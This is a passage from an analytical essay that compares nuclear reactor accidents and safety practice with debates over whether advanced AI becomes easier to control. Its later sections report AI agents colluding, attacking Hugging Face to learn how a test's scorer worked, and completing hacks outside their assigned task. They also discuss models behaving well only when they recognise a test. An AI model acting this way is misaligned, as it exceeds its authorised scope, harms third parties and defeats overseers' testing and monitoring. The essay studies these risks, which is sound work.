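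Afterwards the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required instruments that showed the actual position of such valves, better control rooms and more realistic training. Plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to what they saw without first diagnosing the cause. In December 1979 the operating companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collects fault reports from every American plant and circulates the lessons. It also sends teams, including staff from rival companies, to inspect and grade each plant. The grades are not public, but the chief executives of the other companies see them, and the industry's own insurer takes them into account.

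American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. This increase measures reliability and does not by itself show that a meltdown became less likely. But reliability and safety probably improved together in this industry, because a plant with fewer unplanned shutdowns needs its emergency systems and operators to respond less often.

### Chernobyl

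The RBMK, the Soviet design used at Chernobyl, slowed its neutrons with graphite and cooled its fuel with water. In this design, the water mainly absorbed neutrons. If it boiled away, the graphite kept slowing neutrons but fewer were absorbed, so power increased. MIT OpenCourseWare calls the design severely flawed because of this "positive void coefficient" (the voids are steam bubbles). The RBMK was also cheaper to build than the pressurised-water reactors popular in the West and had no containment structure around the reactor, according to Bowdoin College's *Technological Momentum and System Failure*.

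The Chernobyl accident began as a safety test. If the plant lost outside power, its backup generators would need about a minute to start, according to Lewis-Clark State College's *Nuclear Reactors*. The engineers wanted to know whether the turbine could run the cooling pumps during that time as it slowed down.

On 25 April 1986 the operators began reducing power, but the regional grid controller asked them to wait because the grid needed electricity. The delay pushed the test into the night shift and let xenon, a strong neutron absorber, build up in the core. Power then fell almost to zero. The operators pulled out nearly all the control rods to raise it again, but reached only 200 megawatts of heat, well below the 700 in the test plan. The RBMK was particularly unstable at low power, because the other feedbacks were too weak to offset the effect of the steam.

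The test started at 1:23 in the morning. As the turbine slowed, so did the pumps, more water boiled, and power began to rise. About 36 seconds in, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent the control rods into the core. Graphite sections at the rods' lower ends pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly increased the reaction there. Within seconds, power rose to many times its normal maximum, the fuel burst, and explosions blew the roof off.

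Around thirty workers and firefighters died on the night of the Chernobyl accident or in the next few months. Estimates of the eventual cancer deaths range from about 4,000 among the most exposed people to tens of thousands across Europe, depending mainly on how much harm researchers attribute to very small doses of radiation.

The designers already knew about the problem with the control rods. Soviet engineers had seen it in 1983 while starting up another RBMK in Lithuania, but Chernobyl still did not have the fix three years later. Secrecy made this worse. *How Does an RBMK Reactor Explode* describes an earlier near-disaster at Leningrad, later classified by the state, in which power kept rising after the operators pressed the shutdown button. This source is an anonymous retelling on an internet forum, so it is weak evidence for the details.

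After 1986 the Soviet Union redesigned the RBMK's control rods, made them drop faster and changed the fuel so that steam added less to the reaction. Russia still runs several RBMKs with these changes. In 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow to do internationally what INPO did in America. WANO had no power to give orders, but Soviet and Western operators could now learn about faults at each other's plants.

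### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off Japan. The three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down as designed. The earthquake cut the power lines, so the diesel generators started. About fifty minutes later a tsunami roughly 14 metres high came over defences built for less than half that height. It flooded the generators, the switchgear and most of the batteries.

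With no power and few working instruments, the operators lost cooling at one reactor after another over the next three days. The fuel melted in all three reactors. Hot zirconium and steam again made hydrogen, which leaked into the reactor buildings and exploded. More than 150,000 people left their homes. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation. The hardship of the evacuation led to more than 2,000 deaths, many of them among elderly people moved out of hospitals and care homes.

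The first reactor had a passive cooling system, which could have removed its heat for some hours without pumps. But the system's valves depended on electrical controls. They were shut when the power failed, and the staff did not realise this for hours.

The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, also had a warning from its own engineers, who calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible. Managers asked for further study. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, survived because a different company had built it on higher ground.

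Japan replaced its regulator with a more independent one in 2012 and required every reactor to meet new rules before restarting. American companies bought portable pumps and generators and stored them away from the reactors, so that one flood could not destroy all the emergency equipment. WANO, to which the Tokyo company had belonged all along, began reviewing plants more often and looking at how they would cope with disasters worse than they were designed for.

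### Predictions and the record

Engineers estimate a reactor's safety with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the ways equipment and people can fail, assign each a probability, and add up the probabilities of the combinations that would damage the core. The result is a core-damage frequency per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year).

The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first large study of its kind, estimated a reactor's yearly chance of core damage at about 1 in 20,000. The NRC has since used 1 in 10,000 as a benchmark for existing plants, while an IAEA advisory group set a goal of 1 in 100,000 for new ones. The AP1000's designers calculate a chance of roughly 1 in 2 million for their reactor.

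The world's power reactors have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years, according to the IAEA. In that time, three accidents have damaged five reactor cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

| Source of the figure | Core damage per reactor-year | Damaged cores in 20,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| AP1000, calculated | about 1 in 2 million | 0.01 |
| IAEA advisory goal for new plants | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 |
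| *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) | about 1 in 20,000 | 1 |
| NRC benchmark for existing plants | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| Record | 1 in 4,000 | 5 |

The record is worse than any of the predictions, but by less than it seems. The Fukushima tsunami damaged three of the five cores, so it is better to count accidents, of which there were three. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents would be about a third. At 1 in 20,000 it would be about 8%, and at 1 in 100,000 it would be close to zero. The 1975 study also covered American designs, not the RBMK used at Chernobyl. However, the count leaves out several early and experimental reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit, where part of the fuel melted in 1966.

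The trend is better for Argument A. The first two accidents happened within roughly the first 4,000 reactor-years, and only one has happened in the 16,000 or so since. The accident rate appears to have fallen eightfold, but with only three accidents, this could be chance. If the rate had never changed, there would still be about a one in ten chance of at least two of the three falling in the first fifth of the record. The design changes are stronger evidence, because engineers can say which failures each one prevents.

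Nobody can check the accident rates calculated for the newest designs against experience. If all of the world's 400 or so reactors were as safe as the AP1000's designers calculate, there would be an accident about once every 5,000 years. The estimate therefore depends on the analysts having identified every serious risk. At Fukushima in 2011, the largest risk was a tsunami that the plant's official safety case had treated as too unlikely to plan for.

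### Superintelligence and the second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use reactors to argue for the opposite conclusion about AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that anyone who built artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human intelligence) with anything like current methods would lose control of it, and that everyone would die. Their claim is not about misuse, since they think, as *IABIED Book Review* notes, that nobody could reliably aim such a system at any goal, good or bad.

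They compare controlling a superintelligence to controlling a reactor, which is difficult for four reasons. A runaway reaction moves faster than people can respond (speed), and a very small change in k separates a useful reactor from a disaster (narrow margins). The reaction also feeds itself (self-amplification), and a working plant has many interacting parts and side effects, such as xenon buildup, that simple theory leaves out (complexity). They expect superintelligence to present all four difficulties and a fifth that reactors do not, which is that a failure would leave nobody alive to try again.

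The book's online supplement, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, describes the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under the stands of a Chicago sports ground in 1942. Young men waiting for the draft stacked its bricks, and it had no containment. Fermi raised k to 1.0006, having announced beforehand that the radiation would climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, before he shut the pile down. The formula above gives a similar doubling time of about 100 seconds. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Fermi's theory kept Chicago safe, and they say that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well as he understood the pile.

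Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* develops the point about second attempts, partly through the example of the Viking 1 Mars lander, which could receive software updates by radio. In 1982 engineers sent it a battery update that accidentally overwrote the software that aimed its antenna. This permanently cut off the radio contact they needed to correct the mistake. He argues that a superintelligence would be similar, because every experiment that people survive is by definition an experiment on a system that could not kill them. A system that is able to kill them will be in a different situation and may behave differently, just as handing someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion.

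The reply is that AI systems will have survivable failures first. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who accuses Yudkowsky of often blurring the claim that the first critical attempt has to succeed with the claim that nothing learned before it will help. Christiano expects experiments and ordinary trial and error to teach researchers a lot. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties the critical attempt to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could overpower humanity. Everything before that point is an opportunity to learn. Another commenter says the dispute is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones, which the essay does not settle.

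The history of reactor accidents counts against parts of both positions. Speed, narrow margins and self-amplification describe Chernobyl well, but they had nothing to do with the other two accidents, which were caused by leftover heat after the chain reaction had stopped. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* exaggerates how narrow the margin is when it claims that a reactor explodes if k goes 0.65% further. Some reactors do, but operators deliberately take TRIGA reactors past that point without an explosion. Whether a small error becomes a disaster depends on the feedback, which designers can choose if they understand the system. Nobody has measured an equivalent of the 0.65% margin in AI, or shown that one exists.

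Complexity is the better comparison. All three accidents involved people misreading a complicated plant, and at Chernobyl and Fukushima a safety measure did not work as the staff expected. Chernobyl also supports Yudkowsky's claim that test results from one condition may not hold in another. The reactor had run for more than two years at high power, where it was fairly stable, which gave a misleading picture of how it would behave at 200 megawatts.

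Optimists can point out that the nuclear industry was able to try again after its accidents. The worst one made a region uninhabitable and killed at most thousands of people by official estimates, and the engineers who remained learned from it. But the industry also had smaller warnings before each disaster, at Davis-Besse, in Lithuania and in the 2008 tsunami calculation, and the people who could have acted on them did not act in time. Survivable failures help only if somebody reports them, works out the cause and fixes it everywhere before the next one. The industry created INPO and WANO because this was not happening on its own.

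An industry can learn from a serious failure only if it gets a second attempt. If, hypothetically, one serious failure in ten were unsurvivable, the chance of getting through three would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. For nuclear power, the share of unsurvivable failures was zero, so the industry could learn slowly and still survive its mistakes. An AI industry that learned equally slowly would be safe only if its share were also close to zero.

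Yudkowsky shows that a fatal mistake would be final, but not that one is likely. The likelihood depends on how hard superintelligence is to control and how well lessons from weaker systems carry over. The book's use of reactors is not entirely consistent on this point. Yudkowsky and Soares write that learning to read some of an AI's mind is no more a plan for making it safe than learning what happens inside atoms is a plan for a reactor that doesn't melt down. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* quotes this analogy and calls it misleading. Fermi's knowledge of what happened inside atoms was not a complete plan either, but by Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, that knowledge saved Chicago.

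### Risk thresholds

Nuclear engineers also had to decide how safe a reactor needed to be. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies have skipped this step. They follow Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr separated measuring a risk, which is a job for technical experts, from deciding how much of it people should accept, which in a democracy is a job for the public and its representatives.

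For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year, roughly the everyday risk that people already accept. He proposed that designers aim for a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. Khlaaf and Myers West give this target as 1 in 100 million, though their footnote also gives a figure ten times higher. In a country of 340 million people, the limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year, and the 1-in-100-million target would allow about three.

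Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers have no counterpart to this. The companies write their own safety frameworks, in which they promise that a model will not cause a "catastrophe" but do not give a probability or define the word precisely. They have also borrowed the term "safety case", which in nuclear engineering means a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Khlaaf and Myers West doubt that anyone can make such an argument for a general-purpose model, because nobody has specified its use.

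They are right that the companies building AI should not decide alone how much risk everyone else bears, but they describe the nuclear precedent too favorably. The NRC did not adopt numerical safety goals until 1986, almost thirty years after the first American nuclear power station opened, and the calculations it relied on had the weaknesses described above. The NRC could at least start from known failure rates for pumps and valves, while AI developers have no equivalent data.

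Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss existential risk from AI as speculative and accuse companies of using it to justify lower standards. Applying Starr's limit to that risk would instead justify higher standards. If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone over the next ten years, each person's risk would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the most that Starr would have allowed. Anyone who finds even a 1% chance plausible therefore has a reason to want nuclear-style thresholds for AI, and the more ordinary failures that concern Khlaaf and Myers West are a reason even for those who don't.

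### What fear of nuclear power cost

Many people who think AI worries are excessive cite nuclear power as a warning against too much caution. American support for nuclear energy fell from 70–80% in the early 1970s to below 40% after Three Mile Island, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, which covers a history of reactor risk by the NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock. Utilities and governments that gave up on reactors often burned coal instead, and coal smoke kills people every day, even without an accident.

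Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that coal power in Europe causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, nearly all from air pollution, and that nuclear power causes less than 0.1. A large power station produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so at those rates a coal plant would kill about 200 people annually and a nuclear plant fewer than one. The nuclear figure excludes long-term cancer deaths from Chernobyl, but including them would not change the ranking. Even 60,000 such deaths, near the top of the range of estimates, would add only about 0.6 per terawatt-hour when spread over all the nuclear electricity ever produced.

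Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. The best evidence of the harm done by fear of nuclear power comes from Germany, which closed eight reactors soon after Fukushima and phased out the rest by 2023. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the phase-out, mostly by making coal plants run more, was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, which is far more than radiation from Fukushima is likely to cause.

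American utilities were already cancelling reactor orders before Three Mile Island, because construction costs and interest rates had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast. Fear therefore does not explain every reactor that went unbuilt. Some of the rules that made reactors expensive also helped make them safe, so the low death rate is partly a result of the caution that people now criticise.

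Still, the central claim is correct that caution about nuclear power led to deaths, probably a great many. This matters for AI policy because delaying a useful technology also harms people, and a government that slows AI down should take into account the delay to medical advances and other benefits. But it doesn't show how probable an AI catastrophe is. People overestimated the danger of reactors, and even the worst reactor accident was limited in size. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about whether an AI accident would be limited in the same way, and the death toll from coal is not evidence either way.

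## Whether AI systems become easier to control as they advance

Engineers made warheads and reactors easier to control by finding out why they failed and changing the designs. Argument A assumes that the same will happen with AI. Several well-known researchers agree, but few of them cite nuclear history, and they disagree about what will make AI easier to control.

### The optimists and their comparisons

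Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, rejects the nuclear comparison. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, prepared for a US Senate forum in late 2023, he wrote that AI helps people make better decisions, while nuclear weapons blow up cities. He prefers to compare AI to the electric motor, which can turn a blender or help steer a missile. Of all the optimists, Ng comes closest to saying that AI becomes easier to control as it becomes more capable. He argues that the best models are already smart enough to know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm.

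Ng tested this on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* describes how he gave the model a function that would supposedly start a global thermonuclear war. He then told it to reduce carbon emissions and added that humans were the biggest cause of them. However he worded the request, the model never called the function, and it chose options such as a publicity campaign about climate change. The experiment was informal, but it counts against an old fear that a powerful system would follow an order too literally, with disastrous results, because it didn't understand what people meant.

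Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, compares AI to aircraft. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he says that airliners took decades of fine-tuning to become extremely safe, and that nobody would have put a thousand people on an untested jet. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* describes the same gradual refinement and adds that mistakes may hurt some people, as they did with cars and planes, but will not wipe out humanity. The comparison with planes doesn't support that last claim, because a crash kills at most the people on board and some on the ground, and the dispute is about whether AI failures have a similar limit.

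LeCun also doesn't expect engineers to refine today's large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, into safe human-level AI. He is working on a different design that would plan by searching for actions that meet a given objective. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, he thinks guardrails built into such systems would make them safe. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he says that people will still be in charge of AI systems that solve problems better than they do. If he is right that the design will change, experience with LLMs, good or bad, is weak evidence about their successors.

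In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would not be foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nuclear weapons are the wrong comparison for accidents with civilian AI, and they use nuclear power stations as an example instead. Their analysis excludes military AI. They argue that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe reactors because the harm from a reactor accident falls mainly on the country that runs it. They also note that controlling a reactor requires faster reactions than people have, so engineers built narrow automatic tools for the fast parts while people kept control of the plant as a whole.

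Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to build ways of controlling AI as it becomes more capable, rather than control emerging automatically. They list many methods, most of them borrowed from other fields. Companies can audit a system before release and monitor it afterwards. They can install circuit breakers that stop it automatically, limit its access to what a task needs, and make its actions reversible. A simpler, more dependable AI system can also monitor a more capable one.

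None of these writers argues that AI will become controllable because warheads did. Argument A is therefore a composite, and most people who believe its conclusion would still believe it without the nuclear premise. Their case depends on what developers can do to an AI system but not to a person or an ordinary machine.

### Reaching inside the network

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose make the most technical version of the case in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". Pope had recently won a $50,000 first prize in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. His winning essay disputed the idea that AI's abilities might suddenly leap ahead of its values. Byrnes (2023) quotes Pope and Belrose's main arguments and disputes several of them in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

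Pope and Belrose compare AI to the human brain. Parents can shape a child only from the outside, through example, reward and punishment, and most children still turn out reasonably decent. AI developers have those methods and can also change the network directly.

An LLM contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its output. During training, software measures how far an output is from the desired one and calculates how that error would change if each weight were slightly different. It then adjusts every weight a little:

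new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error ÷ change in weight)

Developers repeat this method, called gradient descent, over huge numbers of examples. It lets them push the whole network towards a behaviour more precisely than any teacher can guide a student.

Developers also need a measure of good behaviour to make a model behave well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and a second network learns to predict their ratings. Developers then adjust the model to get higher predicted ratings. Ng credits this and related techniques with a visible improvement during 2023. He wrote that innocent users had become much less likely to run into toxic output or dangerous instructions than a year earlier.

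Developers can also run the same experiment on a model thousands of times, erasing its memory each time. Belrose adds, in a comment on Byrnes's post, that they can interrupt a system's reasoning, force it to explain itself in human language, or return it to an earlier state. Fixes can spread quickly too. The American military took more than two decades to put modern safety switches in half of its warheads, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every customer at once. The company cannot do this for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because it does not control the copies.

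In these respects AI developers are better placed than nuclear engineers, who could not rerun the Three Mile Island accident from the same moment to try a different response. The disagreement is about how much that advantage helps when the system being trained is smarter than its trainers.

*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* points out that having a model's weights doesn't mean understanding them. The weights make it possible to find out what goes on inside the model, but research on this is slow. Byrnes says that if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably work out why fairly soon, whereas it could take decades to find a satisfying explanation for why an LLM reliably answers "apple" when "banana" would have done just as well. AI developers have far better access to their system's parts than Enrico Fermi had to those of his first reactor, but a much poorer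 theory of how they work.

Pope and Belrose's boldest claim is that gradient descent would remove an AI's secret plan to kill people. They argue that a plot takes up part of the network, and that training would reuse that part for something that improves the score. Byrnes replies that a person can keep a secret desire for years, through millions of thoughts, without the brain's learning erasing it. Belrose answers that nobody should expect the brain's reward system to erase every secret desire, and that such desires are partly a product of that system.

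Neither of them includes a measurement. The claim holds if the plot lowers the model's score during training, because gradient descent works against anything that does. But the effect on the score could be very small. A model that planned to behave well until nobody was checking would also score well in the meantime, so training would do little to remove the plan.

### Systems smarter than people

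Sam Marks, another AI researcher, agrees with much of this in a comment on Byrnes's post. He accepts that developers have several advantages over parents, and that an AI system should have little trouble imitating human value judgements. He is "very optimistic" about LLMs that are not much smarter than the smartest people, but he worries about far smarter systems that behave well in the laboratory and are then deployed in a world where people can't follow most of what they do.

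For such systems, "AI is easy to control" relies on each generation of AI helping people align the next. Another commenter thinks this works if alignment at each step is strong. It may not work if people merely contain each generation by monitoring it, because the tasks eventually become too hard for people to check.

A chain of handovers also works only if every handover preserves alignment. If each had a 99% chance of doing so, ten handovers would all succeed about 90% of the time. At 95% each, they would all succeed about 60% of the time. Pope and Belrose might reply that people can inspect each handover and correct any failure, but that is true only as long as people can recognise a failure.

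Byrnes also objects that the argument applies only to AI that developers train roughly as they train LLMs. He expects the most powerful systems to work more like brains and to change their own weights as they think, so an experiment on such a system would be out of date as soon as the system learned something new. Belrose replies that researchers could let the system learn for a while in different environments and watch what happens. She has seen no reason why this kind of learning should damage alignment more than it damages capability. LeCun also expects another kind of AI to overtake LLMs, but unlike Byrnes, he finds this reassuring.

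Byrnes would still worry if there were an easy technical solution, because people would have to use it. He expects some people to build AI that ruthlessly pursues a goal because they badly want that goal themselves, because they think obedient AI is unethical, or just to see what happens. Belrose replies that decent people have kept dangerous people more or less under control for thousands of years, which suggests that well-behaved AI systems could do the same with rogue ones. This history is reasonable evidence about rivals of roughly equal strength, but weaker evidence about a situation in which one system might be much more capable than the rest, or in which the same training flaw affects most of them.

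Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Belrose confirmed in the same discussion that this estimate leaves out misuse, which is one of the two routes to catastrophe.

### When the system can recognise the test

An AI system learns from text that includes descriptions of how people test AI systems. If it can tell a test from real use, it may behave well only in the test. A reactor can't do this, and Chernobyl's earlier record was misleading only because nobody had properly tested the reactor at low power.

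Training could produce this behaviour without anyone intending it. Marks describes two ways:

- People reward answers that look good to them. If a model becomes able to hide its errors, training will reward hiding them.
- During training, a satisfied user and a pressed thumbs-up button almost always go together. A model could end up aiming for the button, and the two goals would come apart only when it found a way to get one without the other.

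He points out that both problems could appear suddenly as models improve, since training can reward a trick only once the model can perform it. This is a serious objection to the premise that control improves with experience, because good results from weaker systems might stop applying just as systems become dangerous.

To see how much test awareness matters, suppose that one system in ten has a dangerous flaw and that sound systems always pass a certain test. Suppose also that a flawed system misbehaves in 90% of the tests it doesn't recognise, but never misbehaves in a test it does recognise.

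| Flawed system | Chance that it passes | Chance that a system which passed is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Never recognises a test | 10% | about 1% |
| Recognises nine tests in ten | 91% | about 9% |

A pass cuts the risk from 10% to about 1% in the first case but hardly changes it in the second. Repeating the test would still help if whether a system recognised it were a matter of luck each time, because fifty such tests would catch about 99% of the flawed systems. It would not help if a system recognised every test of a certain kind.

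Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. They say the people looking for deception have advantages because they can examine the system's internals, use other AI systems to help, and place further defences around it. They add that people would trust a system with important tasks only after it had performed well on less important ones.

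That last point answers the fear of an AI that misunderstands its instructions, because such a system would probably fail early. It's a weaker answer to the concern that an AI could tell when it was being tested, since a system that behaved well until the stakes were high would pass every earlier stage. AI systems' other advantages are real, but they depend on research into models' internals keeping up with the models.

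Tests can also mislead without any deception. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the developers had accidentally included the answer in their test. Such failures are much more like those in reactors, and ordinary trial and error can fix them.

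### Capability and reliability since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor have also helped to measure whether AI is becoming more dependable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran the models as agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. One set of 165 tasks called for browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. Another 26 simulated an airline's customer service, with bookings to change and refunds to issue. (The original set had 50, but 24 contained errors.)

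Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the agents' tools fail a fifth of the time. For each task they calculated consistency from p, the share of attempts that succeeded:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one with an 80% chance of success on each attempt scores only 0.36. That low score makes sense for anyone who has to depend on the agent. In five tries, it will almost certainly succeed at least once, which is enough for a demonstration, but it has only about a one-in-three chance of succeeding every time.

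Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the others. Most agents handled tool failures well but could still fail when somebody rephrased the request. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of attempting a task. Models got better at estimating their overall success rate, but on the general tasks they became no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

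The results on customer-service rules give the optimists more support. An AI judge checked whether agents made unauthorised changes, charged the wrong amount, skipped identity checks or let customers talk them out of the airline's policy. The newest models broke these rules markedly less often, and serious violations were rare. Rule-following is the part of the study closest to controllability, and it improved much more than consistency did.

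These results come from two benchmarks and from models older than GPT-6 Astra, the flagship that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. They also don't measure alignment. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while it pursues goals its user doesn't share. Still, the study shows that reliability improved little during two years of rapid progress in capability, so A1 can't rest on the assumption that more capable systems will be more reliable.

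In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated researchers, AI systems doing alignment research, had mitigated ten alignment failures. This is early evidence for the chain that Pope and Belrose rely on, although a team can only mitigate failures that somebody has noticed. OpenAI, however, found that the reasoning of its model Astra had become harder to monitor. Belrose lists making a system explain itself in human language as one control, but this is useful only if people can check that the explanation matches what the system is doing.

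In September, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that a pre-release version of Astra sometimes completed attacks nobody had asked for on targets outside its task. The institute had given the model hacking tasks in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off. Such attacks occurred in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

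This doesn't necessarily mean that Astra was more inclined to go beyond its task:

share of runs with a completed attack = share in which the model tries × share of tries that succeed

If both models had tried in 30% of runs, Astra would have succeeded in about 97% of its attempts and the older model in 21%. The whole difference between them would then come from skill. A more skilful model that tries just as often does more damage, so for control to stay as good as it was, attempts have to become rarer at least as fast as skill grows.

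The customer-service results are compatible with the institute's. Handling refunds is a familiar task with written rules and few possible actions, whereas a long hacking exercise gives an agent many more opportunities to stray from its assignment. Newer models may well be better behaved in everyday work and more dangerous in open-ended work, and evidence about everyday work is much easier to collect.

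### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which had been taking part in a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI described the incident in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

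METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own findings the same month in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

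OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but not to attack a real company, so this was a small-scale loss of control. It also shows how AI differs from a reactor. Nuclear engineers have had to deal with operators who hid faults, but never with equipment that tried to find out how it would be tested. The agents were responding to the test itself, and they went outside it to learn how it would score them.

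An optimist could fairly call the incident the kind of survivable failure that made reactors safer. OpenAI and outside investigators published their findings, and the company paused some of its training. The warning was also hard to miss, unlike the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. But OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to find that its own agents were probably responsible, and by then another company had disclosed the break-in. The problem also continued after the first response. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

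The harm also fell on another company. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can leave others to bear the harm from poor safety, and they want regulation to stop this. But they see no clear reason for countries to race each other into unsafe AI, because AI accidents, like nuclear ones, would mostly hurt the country that allowed them. The comparison is weaker for an AI agent that can break into computers anywhere in the world.

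### Multiplying small probabilities

The incident bears on Ng's estimate of the extinction risk too. Earlier in 2023, in a letter called *Existential Risk?*, he had said that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction and would talk to people who thought it could. By the time of the Senate forum he had talked to many of them and still saw no plausible route. His Senate statement offers a rough calculation for the next 100 years, which he describes as hypothetical:

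- A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 0.1%.
- Other leading systems fail to notice and stop it: less than 1%.
- The rogue system gets the means to kill everyone: less than 1%.

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million

Writing the steps down is useful because it lets critics say which one they dispute. But multiplying the probabilities as he does assumes that each stays small even after the earlier steps have gone wrong. If one leading system developed a terrible goal because of a flaw in the way everyone trains AI, the other systems might have the same flaw. A system capable of getting past all the others would also be unusually good at getting hold of weapons. If the second and third probabilities were then 50% and 10%, the result would be 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times higher, even with the first step unchanged. Warhead designers faced the same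 problem when they assumed that two safety switches would fail independently.

At Hugging Face, more than half of the agents joined the attack. They all came from one company, so this does not directly test whether different companies' systems would police each other. But it is some evidence against an estimate that puts the chance of their failing to do so below 1%.

Ng himself thinks the danger that most deserves study is somebody deliberately using AI to cause harm, and his calculation leaves that out.

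### Fewer failures per task, more harm in total

Even a steady fall in the failure rate does not guarantee less harm. For warheads, the total depended on the number of weapons as well as the safety of each one. For AI, it also depends on how much work people hand over, how closely they check it, and how much damage a mistake can do:

expected harm = tasks × failures per task × share of failures nobody catches in time × average harm of an uncaught failure

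The figures in this example are invented:

| | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Failures per task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures nobody catches in time | 10% | 50% |
| Average damage per uncaught failure | $10 | $100 |
| Total damage per year | $100,000 | $50 million |

The later system is ten times more reliable and causes 500 times as much damage. Because it is more reliable, people naturally use it more, check it less and trust it with more valuable work. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but may be unacceptable if it works alone.

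For ordinary mistakes, this increase could be a good bargain. A hundred times as many tasks also produce a great deal more value, and $50 million is a small price for 10 billion useful tasks. Catastrophes are different, because no amount of useful work makes up for one. If each task carried a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, and the chances were independent, then:

chance of at least one disaster in n tasks = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)ⁿ

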